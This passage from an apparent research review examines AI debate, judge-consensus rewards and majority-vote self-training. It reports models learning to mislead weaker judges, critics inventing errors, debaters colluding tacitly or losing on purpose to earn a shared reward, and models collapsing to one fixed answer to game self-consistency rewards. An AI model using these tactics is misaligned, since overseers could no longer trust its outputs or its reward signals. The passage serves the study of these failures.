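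The researchers also trained the critic with the answer key while keeping the solver fixed. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly, so a critic that can identify the right verdict may still struggle to win the judge's vote. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too noisy to teach the critic much, or may too rarely change its initial assessment.

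### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues believe that the critic must train alongside the solver. The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result using best-of-N selection instead of training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange. Its score *J* was the probability it gave to the answer "yes, the solution is correct".

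This large pool lets the researchers vary the pressure on each debater separately. If the critic picks the most damaging of *m* critiques, the value of a solution *a* is

value(*a*) = expected minimum of *J*(*a*, *c*₁), …, *J*(*a*, *c*ₘ)

and the solver submits whichever of its *n* solutions has the highest value. Setting *m* to 1 gives a critic who makes no effort to choose, and leaving out the critiques gives a lone solver.

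On ten programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, choosing the lone solver's best-scoring solution raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the same selection raised the solver's accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Selection with a weak judge can therefore raise accuracy on one kind of task and lower it on another. Without an answer key, the two cases would have looked the same, because the win rate rose in both.

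Choosing the most damaging critique added almost nothing to the solver's average accuracy. One possible explanation, from a comment on the post, is that extra critiques help mostly because averaging the judge's score over them reduces noise, and that choosing the most damaging one adds little except on the programming problems when the solver can reply. Replies raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

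The averages obscure differences between problems. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, because it could find an input on which the program failed. One of these problems asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A wrong solution used a formula that happened to fit the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a network with two arms of length one and wrongly concluded that it was right there, which left the solution with a score of 0.59. A stronger critic tested the same network, said that the formula gives 6 when the answer is 4, and brought the score down to zero. The critic deserved to win because the formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5, not 4.

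The two groups may disagree about the critic because training can teach a solver tricks that work across many problems, while best-of-N starts afresh on each one. A frozen critic may not keep up with a solver that is learning such tricks. This explanation would fit the finding that judges' weaknesses generalise across questions, but the evidence from both groups is limited. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covers 28 problems and does not settle whether stronger critics help, and Google DeepMind used frozen critics only in preliminary runs.

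### When a critic improves the verdict

A critic can improve the reward only if it improves the judges' votes. Elasky and colleagues measured whether it does, without any training, by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a solver argues for its own answer and no critic objects. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with five pairings of a debater model and a weaker judge. Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and on wrong answers, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly.

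Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In at least 91% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had worked through the question for itself.

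The judges in the other two pairs relied on the critic's statements and merely summarised them. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B model did its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% after a critic had spoken. A critic can therefore make a judge do less checking of its own. The critic's first statement produced all the benefit, and further rounds changed almost no verdicts.

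An earlier report from the same project (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, level in four and better in one. The later paper does not directly overturn this finding, because much of the design changed. The earlier report used smaller models, for example GPT-5-mini as debaters and GPT-5-nano as judge, and some different problems. In half of its conditions, two solvers defended rival solutions, a format the later paper dropped.

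That format produced the worst failure. When both GPT-5-mini solvers were wrong on a programming problem, the judge gave the right verdict in 11% of debates, compared with 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident opponents argue assumes one must be right. Policy debates usually have this form, with two advocates for rival answers, so the negative result may be the more relevant one for the road charge.

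### Whether a better judge prevents gaming

A developer could try to reduce gaming by using a stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues write that gaming gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether gaming depends on the gap between the two models or only on the judge's quality. Wang trained two small Qwen models on primary-school mathematics against eight different judges, with no critic.

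Wang measured the damage by the fraction of the judge's remaining resistance that training wore away. If FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is its value before training, then

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

For the smaller solver, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter judge (a fooled fraction of 0.37) and from 45% to 99% with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge (a fooled fraction of nearly 1).

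Judges that were initially better at separating right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings. The size of a judge's advantage over its solver did not predict how quickly it was fooled. In one comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage was half fooled after about 26 steps, and the judge with the smaller advantage after about 90. Twelve pairings are too few to determine statistically whether the judge's initial skill or its advantage over the solver explains the results. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, so the experiment provides little evidence about the situation Kenton and colleagues studied.

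Size alone does not make a judge hard to fool either. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent, ordinary solutions with a small error. In one, every step is correct until the last, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. An overseer who searched the transcripts for strange phrases or flattery would have missed this error.

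Another way to strengthen a judge is to let it reason before it decides. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used the scores of a "gold" judge, OpenAI's large model gpt-oss-120b, in place of correct answers. They trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate those scores, then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges.

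When the training judge scored without reasoning first, its scores again rose towards the maximum while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed this fall but did not prevent it. When the training judge reasoned first and had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge's scores kept rising, which looked like success.

But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these models, they found that it had learned to mislead judges about what the request required and how well the response met it, instead of doing what users asked. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected did this. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing section of a popular benchmark, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the baseline in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above several much larger systems.

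Testing the judges beforehand gave little warning of how training against them would turn out. On a fixed test set, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge slightly less than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion did, yet training against the two had very different results. The experiment also casts doubt on a proposal in the blog post by Kenton and colleagues to use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth on questions without an answer key. This check would catch a trick that works only on the weaker judge but miss one that works on both, and Liu and colleagues show that training can find such a trick without ever querying the stronger judge.

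### Whether a dishonest critic matters

In a blog post, Kenton and colleagues respond to worries about the critic's behaviour by saying that debate can be working correctly even when the critic lies. The critic's job is to put pressure on the solver's first answer, and after training a developer deploys only that answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts.

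Training can still favour right solutions when a dishonest critic wins some of the votes. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the average. Suppose a right solution would win 80% of the votes and a wrong one 40%, and a dishonest critic halves both figures. The right solution still wins twice as many votes, so training still favours it. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point, that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. But if the critic wins every vote, all solutions score zero and the solver has nothing to learn from. That may be what happened in the runs without a word limit.

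Some results also support the reply. Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. The solver in the concurrent Qwen experiment also improved while the judge was rejecting its correct solutions.

Still, the reply depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. A single model plays both roles, so a developer who discards the critic's text still deploys a model that has practised deceiving judges. The experiment doesn't show whether that habit spreads to other tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn of a similar spread in another context, where a coding agent that earns reward by tampering with tests might learn in general that the ends justify the means. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk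 but take twice the memory.

The reply also assumes that only the solver's answer matters. On a question like the road charge, people may want the debate itself, so that they can hear the considerations on each side and decide for themselves. A critic who invents quotations makes the debate less useful for that. In mathematics, the researchers could use an answer key to confirm that the first answers stayed good despite the critic, but they would have no such check on a question of value.

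### What carries over to judge consensus

These experiments all rewarded one side's share of the votes, not agreement among the judges. A solver who loses all eight votes earns nothing, even though the judges agree perfectly. The eight votes in the Google DeepMind experiment also came from a single model, so their agreement shows only how reliably that model gives the same verdict.

The findings about how debaters exploit judges also apply to consensus. When a trick turns a six-to-two vote into eight to nothing, the vote share rises from 0.75 to 1 and consensus rises from 0.57 to 1. Someone who saw only the consensus could not tell a critic who wins every vote by shouting from an honest debate about an easy problem, because both produce a consensus of 1. A more varied panel might not help, since the model that Liu and colleagues trained to score well with a Qwen judge also scored well with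 two OpenAI models. However, the Qwen judge had learned from one of those two, so the three were not independent.

The encouraging findings about critics depend on the critic gaining whenever the solver loses, so they carry over much less well when a developer rewards both debaters for agreement among the judges. The critic then no longer gains by exposing the solver, and the two may do better by colluding. Kenton and colleagues state that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win.

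## Paying both debaters for agreement: collusion and bland arguments

A developer who rewards judge consensus gives both debaters the same reward, and therefore a common interest. Irving and colleagues considered another shared reward in their original proposal. Since training a powerful model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, they considered rewarding both debaters when both argue honestly. They concluded that this seemed to make matters worse, because debaters have to be opponents to expose each other's mistakes.

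### A game with a shared reward

A developer would probably mix the two rewards rather than drop the contest altogether. Suppose each debater receives

reward = (1 − λ) × win share + λ × consensus

where win share is the debater's average vote share over many debates and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on consensus. Each debater can argue in one of two styles. It can *contest*, making specific claims and attacking the opponent's, or it can be *bland* and avoid any claim that a judge might dispute. A contesting opponent of the road charge describes what a night cleaner with no bus home would pay each month. A bland one remarks that the city must balance clean air with fairness. The following figures are invented.

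| Debaters | Win shares | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Both contest | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 |
| One contests, one is bland | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Both are bland | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 |

Consensus is lowest when both debaters contest the question, because the judges then have two serious cases and weigh them differently. When both debaters are bland, the judges have little to go on and decide from their priors. Judges with similar priors vote alike, so they nearly always agree. The two debaters still split the wins equally over many questions, because each defends the favoured side half the time and wins those debates almost unanimously.

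To find where training would settle, we ask when a debater gains by switching from contesting to blandness while its opponent stays put.

1. If the opponent contests, switching costs 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of win share and adds 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 of consensus. It pays when 0.25λ > 0.3(1 − λ), which means λ above 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55.
2. If the opponent is bland, switching costs 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 of win share and adds only 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 of consensus. It pays when 0.10λ > 0.3(1 − λ), which means λ above 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

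When λ is below 0.55, contesting is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so both debaters contest. Between 0.55 and 0.75, each debater does best by choosing the opposite of what its opponent does, so the stable outcome is that one contests and the other deliberately loses by being bland. From 0.75 upwards, both are bland. The next table gives a debater's reward at one value of λ in each range.

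| λ | Both contest | Contesting against bland | Bland against contesting | Both bland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Whenever λ is above zero, two bland debaters each earn more than two contesting ones. At λ = 0.2, they would each earn 0.59 instead of 0.52. But they don't stay bland, because either could earn 0.81 by contesting while the other stayed bland. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the incentive to defect helps the judges. That protection disappears if the developer trains both debaters on the sum of their rewards, because at any λ above zero the sum is highest when both are bland.

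A developer who raised λ step by step would see consensus jump from 0.60 to 0.85 and then to 0.95. Both jumps would look like progress, but the judges would hear less argument after each one. At middle values of λ, the verdict also depends on which debater gives way. A single model playing both parts could learn to give way whenever it argues the side the judges already disfavour, so they would hear a strong case only for what they already believed.

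The thresholds depend on the panel. Suppose the judges are people who disagree about the road charge from the start. A bland debate leaves them as divided as before, so let consensus be 0.60 when both debaters are bland. Contesting against a bland opponent now brings more votes and more consensus, so it is always better. The first threshold stays at 0.55, and above it one debater loses on purpose, even when consensus is the entire reward. Rewarding consensus therefore encourages bland arguments when the judges are similar AIs, and encourages one debater to lose on purpose when the judges are divided.

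### Collusion without an agreement

The debaters in this example can collude without communicating or intending to. Suppose the model samples many debates about the road charge, and in one of them the critic happens to leave out the shift workers. The vote is less divided than usual and both debaters get a higher reward, so the training algorithm makes the omission more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the debaters behave as though they had agreed to avoid the subject. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when competing firms keep prices high without making an agreement, and reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of coordination by trial and error.

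Feedback can push models toward collusion even before any training. *PROVE* (2026) analyses a game in which language-model agents accept or reject one another's work. If *p* is the probability that a colleague's work is correct, accepting it has an expected reward of 10*p* and rejecting it 10(1 − *p*). Accepting the work without asking for evidence therefore brings the most reward whenever *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the expected reward is 9 for accepting and 1 for rejecting. *PROVE* calls this collusion and stresses that the models are not malfunctioning. The agents drifted into it during the game by reflecting on their feedback.

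One remedy is to penalize accepting bad work. According to *PROVE*, the penalty's weight would have to exceed about 11 in that environment, and the required weight grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The required weight also changes during training, because *p* does.

Choosing a safe value of λ runs into the same difficulty, because the thresholds can shift during training. Suppose training makes the judges less responsive to argument, so that contesting against a bland opponent wins only 0.6 of the votes instead of 0.8. If the consensus figures stay the same, the two thresholds fall from 0.55 and 0.75 to 0.29 and 0.50. A developer who chose λ = 0.4 at the start, comfortably below both thresholds, would now be training one debater to lose on purpose.

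*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports training language models to play Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game, against copies of themselves under a fully cooperative, partly competitive or strictly competitive objective. The models improved a great deal under the first two objectives but very little under strict competition, where they tended to overfit. The improvement was welcome because players in a negotiation should look for joint gains, but debaters rewarded for consensus gain jointly by saying less. The experiment had no judge and no arguments about a question, so it shows only that models can find shared gains through self-play in a language game.

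### Conformity when models debate without a judge

Language models may already tend to agree before anyone rewards them for it. The evidence comes from *multi-agent debate*, in which several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers and usually take a vote. Unlike in the debate Irving and colleagues proposed, no model is rewarded for winning. Agreement here means agreement among the debaters. The four studies below trained no models, and all used questions with an answer key.

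In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small open model debate for three rounds. As a control, ten copies revised their answers the same number of times without seeing each other's. On hard science and logic questions, copies of a Qwen model reached 90% agreement and 61% accuracy when they debated, compared with 82% agreement and 67% accuracy when they worked alone. At least one debating copy had the right answer 74% of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote. Debaters adopted the most common answer from the previous round in 86% of cases, and still did so in 77% when they saw answers from only two other copies instead of nine.

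Agreement sometimes falls along with accuracy. In the same study, a Ministral model did worse on arithmetic problems when it was given the other agents' reasoning. Its accuracy was 21% after debate, compared with 48% when it worked alone, and its agreement was 42%, compared with 55%. Low agreement would have been a useful warning in this case.

The effect of debate also depends on the kind of question. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models. On common-sense questions, every group was less accurate after two rounds of debate than if it had voted on its first answers, although the smallest drops were within the margin of error. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved. Models often abandoned a right answer for another model's wrong one. The instructions may have encouraged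 this, since they told each model to use the other solutions "as additional advice", whereas a critic in a contest has a reason to attack them.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) came closer to imitating a consensus reward. They used prompts to give each debater one of eight personalities, from a troublemaker told to insist on independent reasoning to a peacemaker told to seek harmony even if accuracy suffers. Without a judge, groups did worst when every debater was highly agreeable and best when they combined peacemakers and troublemakers. When a separate judge decided, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

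The "disagreement collapse" rate is based on debates in which the models disagreed at first and at least one was right. It is the share of those debates that did not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. The rate was 86% for two copies of a Llama model on common-sense questions. That figure includes debates in which the two went on disagreeing, so it overstates how often they gave in to each other.

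The main evidence in favor of debate comes from Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Across 6,925 debates among three copies of the same model, debating turned a right majority wrong 251 times and a wrong majority right 804 times. In a follow-up with reasoning models, debating also produced more correct answers than revising alone, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna found the reverse for small models.

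The risk that debaters will abandon a correct majority answer varies widely between models. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Llama model revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost a correct majority 8.5% of the time and Sonnet 2.2%. Six Qwen models averaged 25%, while the one DeepSeek model lost none. How much debaters move towards each other is therefore a poor guide to whether they are moving towards the right answer. Stronger models seem to conform less blindly when they aren't rewarded for agreeing, but these results cannot show whether that would still be true after training with such a reward.

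### Systems trained to win a group's endorsement

No published experiment appears to have trained two debaters by rewarding them when a panel of judges agrees. Researchers have trained debaters on judges' votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, and have trained single models to match the majority of their own answers. The closest evidence on contested questions comes from systems that write a statement for a group of people to endorse.

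Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early consensus-finding system at DeepMind. Small groups of people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy food. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. They also trained a reward model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's own opinion. The language model then drafted 16 statements, and the system used best-of-N selection, without reinforcement learning, to present the one with the highest predicted average agreement.

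When a question had divided a group, one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from every member 41% of the time. The system might have achieved this with platitudes that anyone would accept, so Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of its input. The excluded members agreed with the statement 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. If the statement had been purely generic, the excluded members would have agreed with it as much as the others did.

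A statement can use the members' opinions and still avoid what divides them. Bakker and colleagues print an example about whether to lower speed limits, picked at random from statements on divisive questions. One participant wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones reduced in built-up areas. A third thought the limits were mostly fine. The statement says current limits are appropriate and recommends stricter enforcement and more education about fuel and pollution. It mentions everyone's concerns but proposes no lower limits, although two of the three participants wanted them in at least some places.

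The researchers also tried to protect dissenters by changing how the system combined the predicted scores. One version maximised the average and another maximised the agreement of the least satisfied member. They found no reliable difference between the two versions in average agreement or in the agreement of the strongest dissenter.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) tested Google DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people. Like the earlier system, it uses a model trained to write draft statements and a model trained to predict each group member's preferences, but it chooses among the drafts by simulating a ranked election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

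People preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Outside readers also found them clearer and more informative, which suggests they weren't bland. But the human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. The outside readers also saw no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority view.

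To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used a text-analysis model to place every opinion and statement on a line running from agreement to disagreement with the proposal. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. So the minority gained influence when its members could object to a draft, much as a critic in a debate brings in what the first speaker left out. But the measure records only a statement's position between the two sides, and a statement can be in the middle because it is a real compromise or because it avoids the question.

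Opinions also changed. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% before the discussion to 39% after it. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change. The majority side gained members in 29–32% of the discussions and the minority side in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no link between statements that leaned towards the majority and people who moved that way. They also answer the objection that agreement may be the wrong aim. They say that a group statement can report several opinions, and that people who still disagree may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

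Critics have questioned both the guarantee to minorities and the aim of consensus. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority's influence is an average over the experiments, so no particular group is guaranteed influence. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas does not hold that a discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Participants in the experiments never spoke to each other. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

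Larger groups may be harder to represent fairly. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented people who thought they held a minority view less well than it represented everyone else. The study measured summaries rather than statements selected for endorsement, so a consensus reward cannot have caused this gap, but training with such a reward would start from models that already have it.

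In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), some of the Habermas Machine's creators also worry that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They reply that the statements for small groups were informative, and suggest starting with groups of that size. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table and then combine the results in stages, and people could inspect the statement at every stage. They also propose using AI critics, or even debate, to check the final statements. Nobody has yet shown that the staged method keeps the substance, and each stage adds another round of selection for what people will accept.

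### Whether vague statements win more agreement

The prediction that debaters rewarded for agreement will make bland arguments assumes that vague statements are easier to agree on. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, reports that people on different sides usually agree more easily on harmless or abstract statements than on concrete ones. It warns that selecting for agreement may produce common ground too thin to support a peace agreement.

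Three of the project's researchers later helped to test this idea. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure how vague a policy is by asking a varied group whether it permits a series of concrete cases. For each case,

ambiguity = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the group's average judgement, from 0 for "forbidden" to 1 for "permitted". The policy's score is the average over all cases. Suppose we ask whether a proposal for the road charge would let night nurses drive in free. If the proposal promises "fair treatment for essential workers" and half the group thinks it covers the nurses, the ambiguity is 1. If it lists the exemptions and 90% read it the same way, the ambiguity is 0.36.

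Dong and colleagues applied the measure to four public consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Participants in each had split into two camps, and the researchers scored each statement by its support in the camp that liked it less. Vaguer statements did not score higher. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, the vaguer ones drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more that were neutral or only slightly favourable. The number of people who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

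This is the best evidence against a simple link between blandness and agreement, but the researchers trained nothing. They compared existing statements, which also differ in length and other ways. Language models simulated the human judges, and in the one area where the researchers compared these simulated judgements with real ones, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.48.

The result also fits the worked example better than it may seem to. The bland arguments in that example leave the judges' opinions unchanged, which produces consensus if the judges already agree but not if they are split into two camps. Judge consensus also lacks a safeguard that endorsement ratings have. A statement's average rating falls if it turns strong supporters into lukewarm ones. A panel's votes record only which side each judge chose, so a lukewarm vote counts as much as an enthusiastic one and debaters are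 not penalized for being bland.

### How far a constant-sum reward helps

The standard defence against collusion is to give the debaters no shared reward. With λ = 0, the game in the example is constant-sum again, so no change of style can benefit both debaters. Two bland debaters would each get a reward of 0.5, and either could raise its reward to 0.8 by contesting. Kenton and colleagues say they try to reward models in a way that "locally precludes collusion". They start from models that do not yet collude, and each training step then favours whichever debater beats the other.

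The defence works only if the debaters are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, because they may be pursuing goals that the debate reward does not measure. They therefore advise against using debate with untrained debaters to monitor models that a developer already distrusts. The developer should first train the models to debate, and only then hold occasional full debates to catch bad behaviour.

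A constant-sum reward also works only if judges respond to argument. If a judge model penalizes sharp claims, so that a debater who contests claims wins only 40% of the votes against a bland opponent, both debaters will become bland even without a consensus term in the reward. The average reward won't reveal this, because in constant-sum self-play it is always 0.5, however hard the debaters argue. A developer would have to look at the transcripts, for instance by counting how many of the opponent's specific claims each debater answers.

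Any bonus that goes to both debaters, whether for agreement among the judges or for a civil tone, gives them a shared interest in earning it. A developer can keep the debate competitive by adding the panel's agreement to the winner's reward and subtracting it from the loser's, but that largely recreates the reward for vote share. A developer can also favor bland debates without changing the reward. If they finish ten constant-sum training runs and keep the one with the highest judge agreement, they select for debaters who leave the judges little to disagree about.

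## Rewarding consistent answers: confidence without correctness

A developer with no answer key can also reward a model for agreeing with itself, which requires no judges. When a language model answers a mathematics problem many times, its most common answer is usually more likely to be right than a single attempt, so that answer can stand in for the answer key. Rewarding the model for matching it raises the model's verdict consistency and can, at least for a while, raise its accuracy too.

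### The majority-vote reward

For each question, the model writes *N* solutions and a program reads off their final answers. Each solution *y* then earns

reward(*y*) = 1 if its answer is the most common of the *N* answers, and 0 otherwise

The average reward over the *N* solutions is the share that gave the most common answer, which is the formula for verdict consistency. Some variants also count votes on a reworded version of the question.

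Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the old model, so training maximises

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the old model

where β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the majority answer had probability *p* before, it now has

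*p*′ = *p* × e^(1/β) / [*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*]

The right answer appears nowhere in this formula. Whichever answer was already the most common becomes more common still.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. The wrong answer's weight grows from 0.45 to 3.33 while the other answers' combined weight stays at 0.55, so the wrong answer's new probability is 3.33/3.88, or 86%. The right answer's probability drops to 0.35/3.88, or 9%. The next round starts from these new probabilities.

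| Answer | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but most common | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| Right | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| All others | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The table assumes that each new model becomes the reference for the next round. If the penalty kept pulling towards the original model, the wrong answer would stop at 86%. Real training also takes small steps, so it moves only part of this distance in each round.

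*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect sharpening and proves a general version of it. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training, which is reasonable if *N* is large, and that every update makes that answer more likely. Its probability then converges to one. In the example, the combined probability of all other answers eventually shrinks about 7.4-fold per round. The final model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, and only its reasoning still varies.

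He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. The model's default answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy. For example, a model might be tested on ten questions. On six of them, the right answer is its most common answer, at 60%. On the other four, it gives the right answer 35% of the time and a wrong answer more often, as in the table. A single attempt is right 50% of the time on average. After complete sharpening, the model is always right on the six questions and always wrong on the four, so its accuracy is 60%. A developer without an answer key would see the average reward rise from 54% to 100%, but couldn't tell that the model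 no longer ever answers four of the questions correctly.

Sharpening alone would leave accuracy at 60% in this example, because each question keeps its original majority answer. In long experiments accuracy falls much further, so the majority answers must be changing too.

### Rise and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on three collections of problems, rewarding answers that matched the most common answer among 32 solutions to each problem. They tested it on contest problems from outside those collections. On two of the collections, the majority-vote reward worked about as well as an answer key, and the model's accuracy peaked at roughly twice its level before training.

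On DAPO, the third and largest collection, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while accuracy with the answer key kept rising. The same thing happened on one of the other collections when the researchers trained for more than two passes through it, so the good result there depended on stopping in time.

After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every question. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this is an optimal response to the reward. A model that gives one fixed answer to everything always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward, and a fixed answer is probably easier to learn than mathematics. Their drift penalty had a strength of only 0.001, which gives a multiplier of e^1000 in the formula above, so the penalty could hardly restrain the sharpening.

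He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent this. With a smaller Qwen model on the same DAPO problems, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of solutions per question. With nearly every setting, accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. When they combined the most stable settings, the collapse still came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

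They also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text, which failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made solutions very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty made the model pad its solutions with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, print two responses from a small Qwen model that they trained on science questions with the majority-vote reward. On a question about a sucrose solution, the model's reasoning reaches the right answer, 68.4 grams. On a question about a moment of inertia, its reasoning contains the right expression. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer. All the model's other attempts at these questions also ended in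 0, so each response earned full reward. The model had improved at first but collapsed after about 500 training steps.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warn that a model could game majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. They propose rewarding a solution when its intermediate steps point to its final answer and not to the answers of other attempts. This comparison needs several different answers, so it doesn't work once every attempt ends in 0. They therefore add a bonus for unusual reasoning steps, to keep the attempts varied.

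A developer could notice a collapse like this without an answer key. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward and the drift from the original model both jumped when accuracy fell, and anyone who read the outputs would have seen the problem. Before that point, wrong majority answers gradually become more entrenched without any such signal. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop training early, but no such set can be made for questions of value.

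He and colleagues suggest using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse did gain more. The test itself requires an answer key, because the researchers define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones. They nevertheless describe it as needing no labels.

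### Rewarding the majority after a debate

Researchers at Meta have applied the same kind of reward to debate. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, call their method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, or MACA. Three copies of a small model hold a multi-agent debate on each question, without a judge, and revise their answers once. The most common final answer becomes the label for that question, and the researchers then train the model in one of several ways:

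- *Imitation*: the model learns to reproduce the solutions that reached the majority answer.
- *Matching reward*: the model writes new solutions and earns 1 for each that ends in the majority answer.
- *Preference pairs*: the model learns to make majority solutions more likely and minority solutions less likely, using direct preference optimisation or a similar method that doesn't need the examples in pairs.

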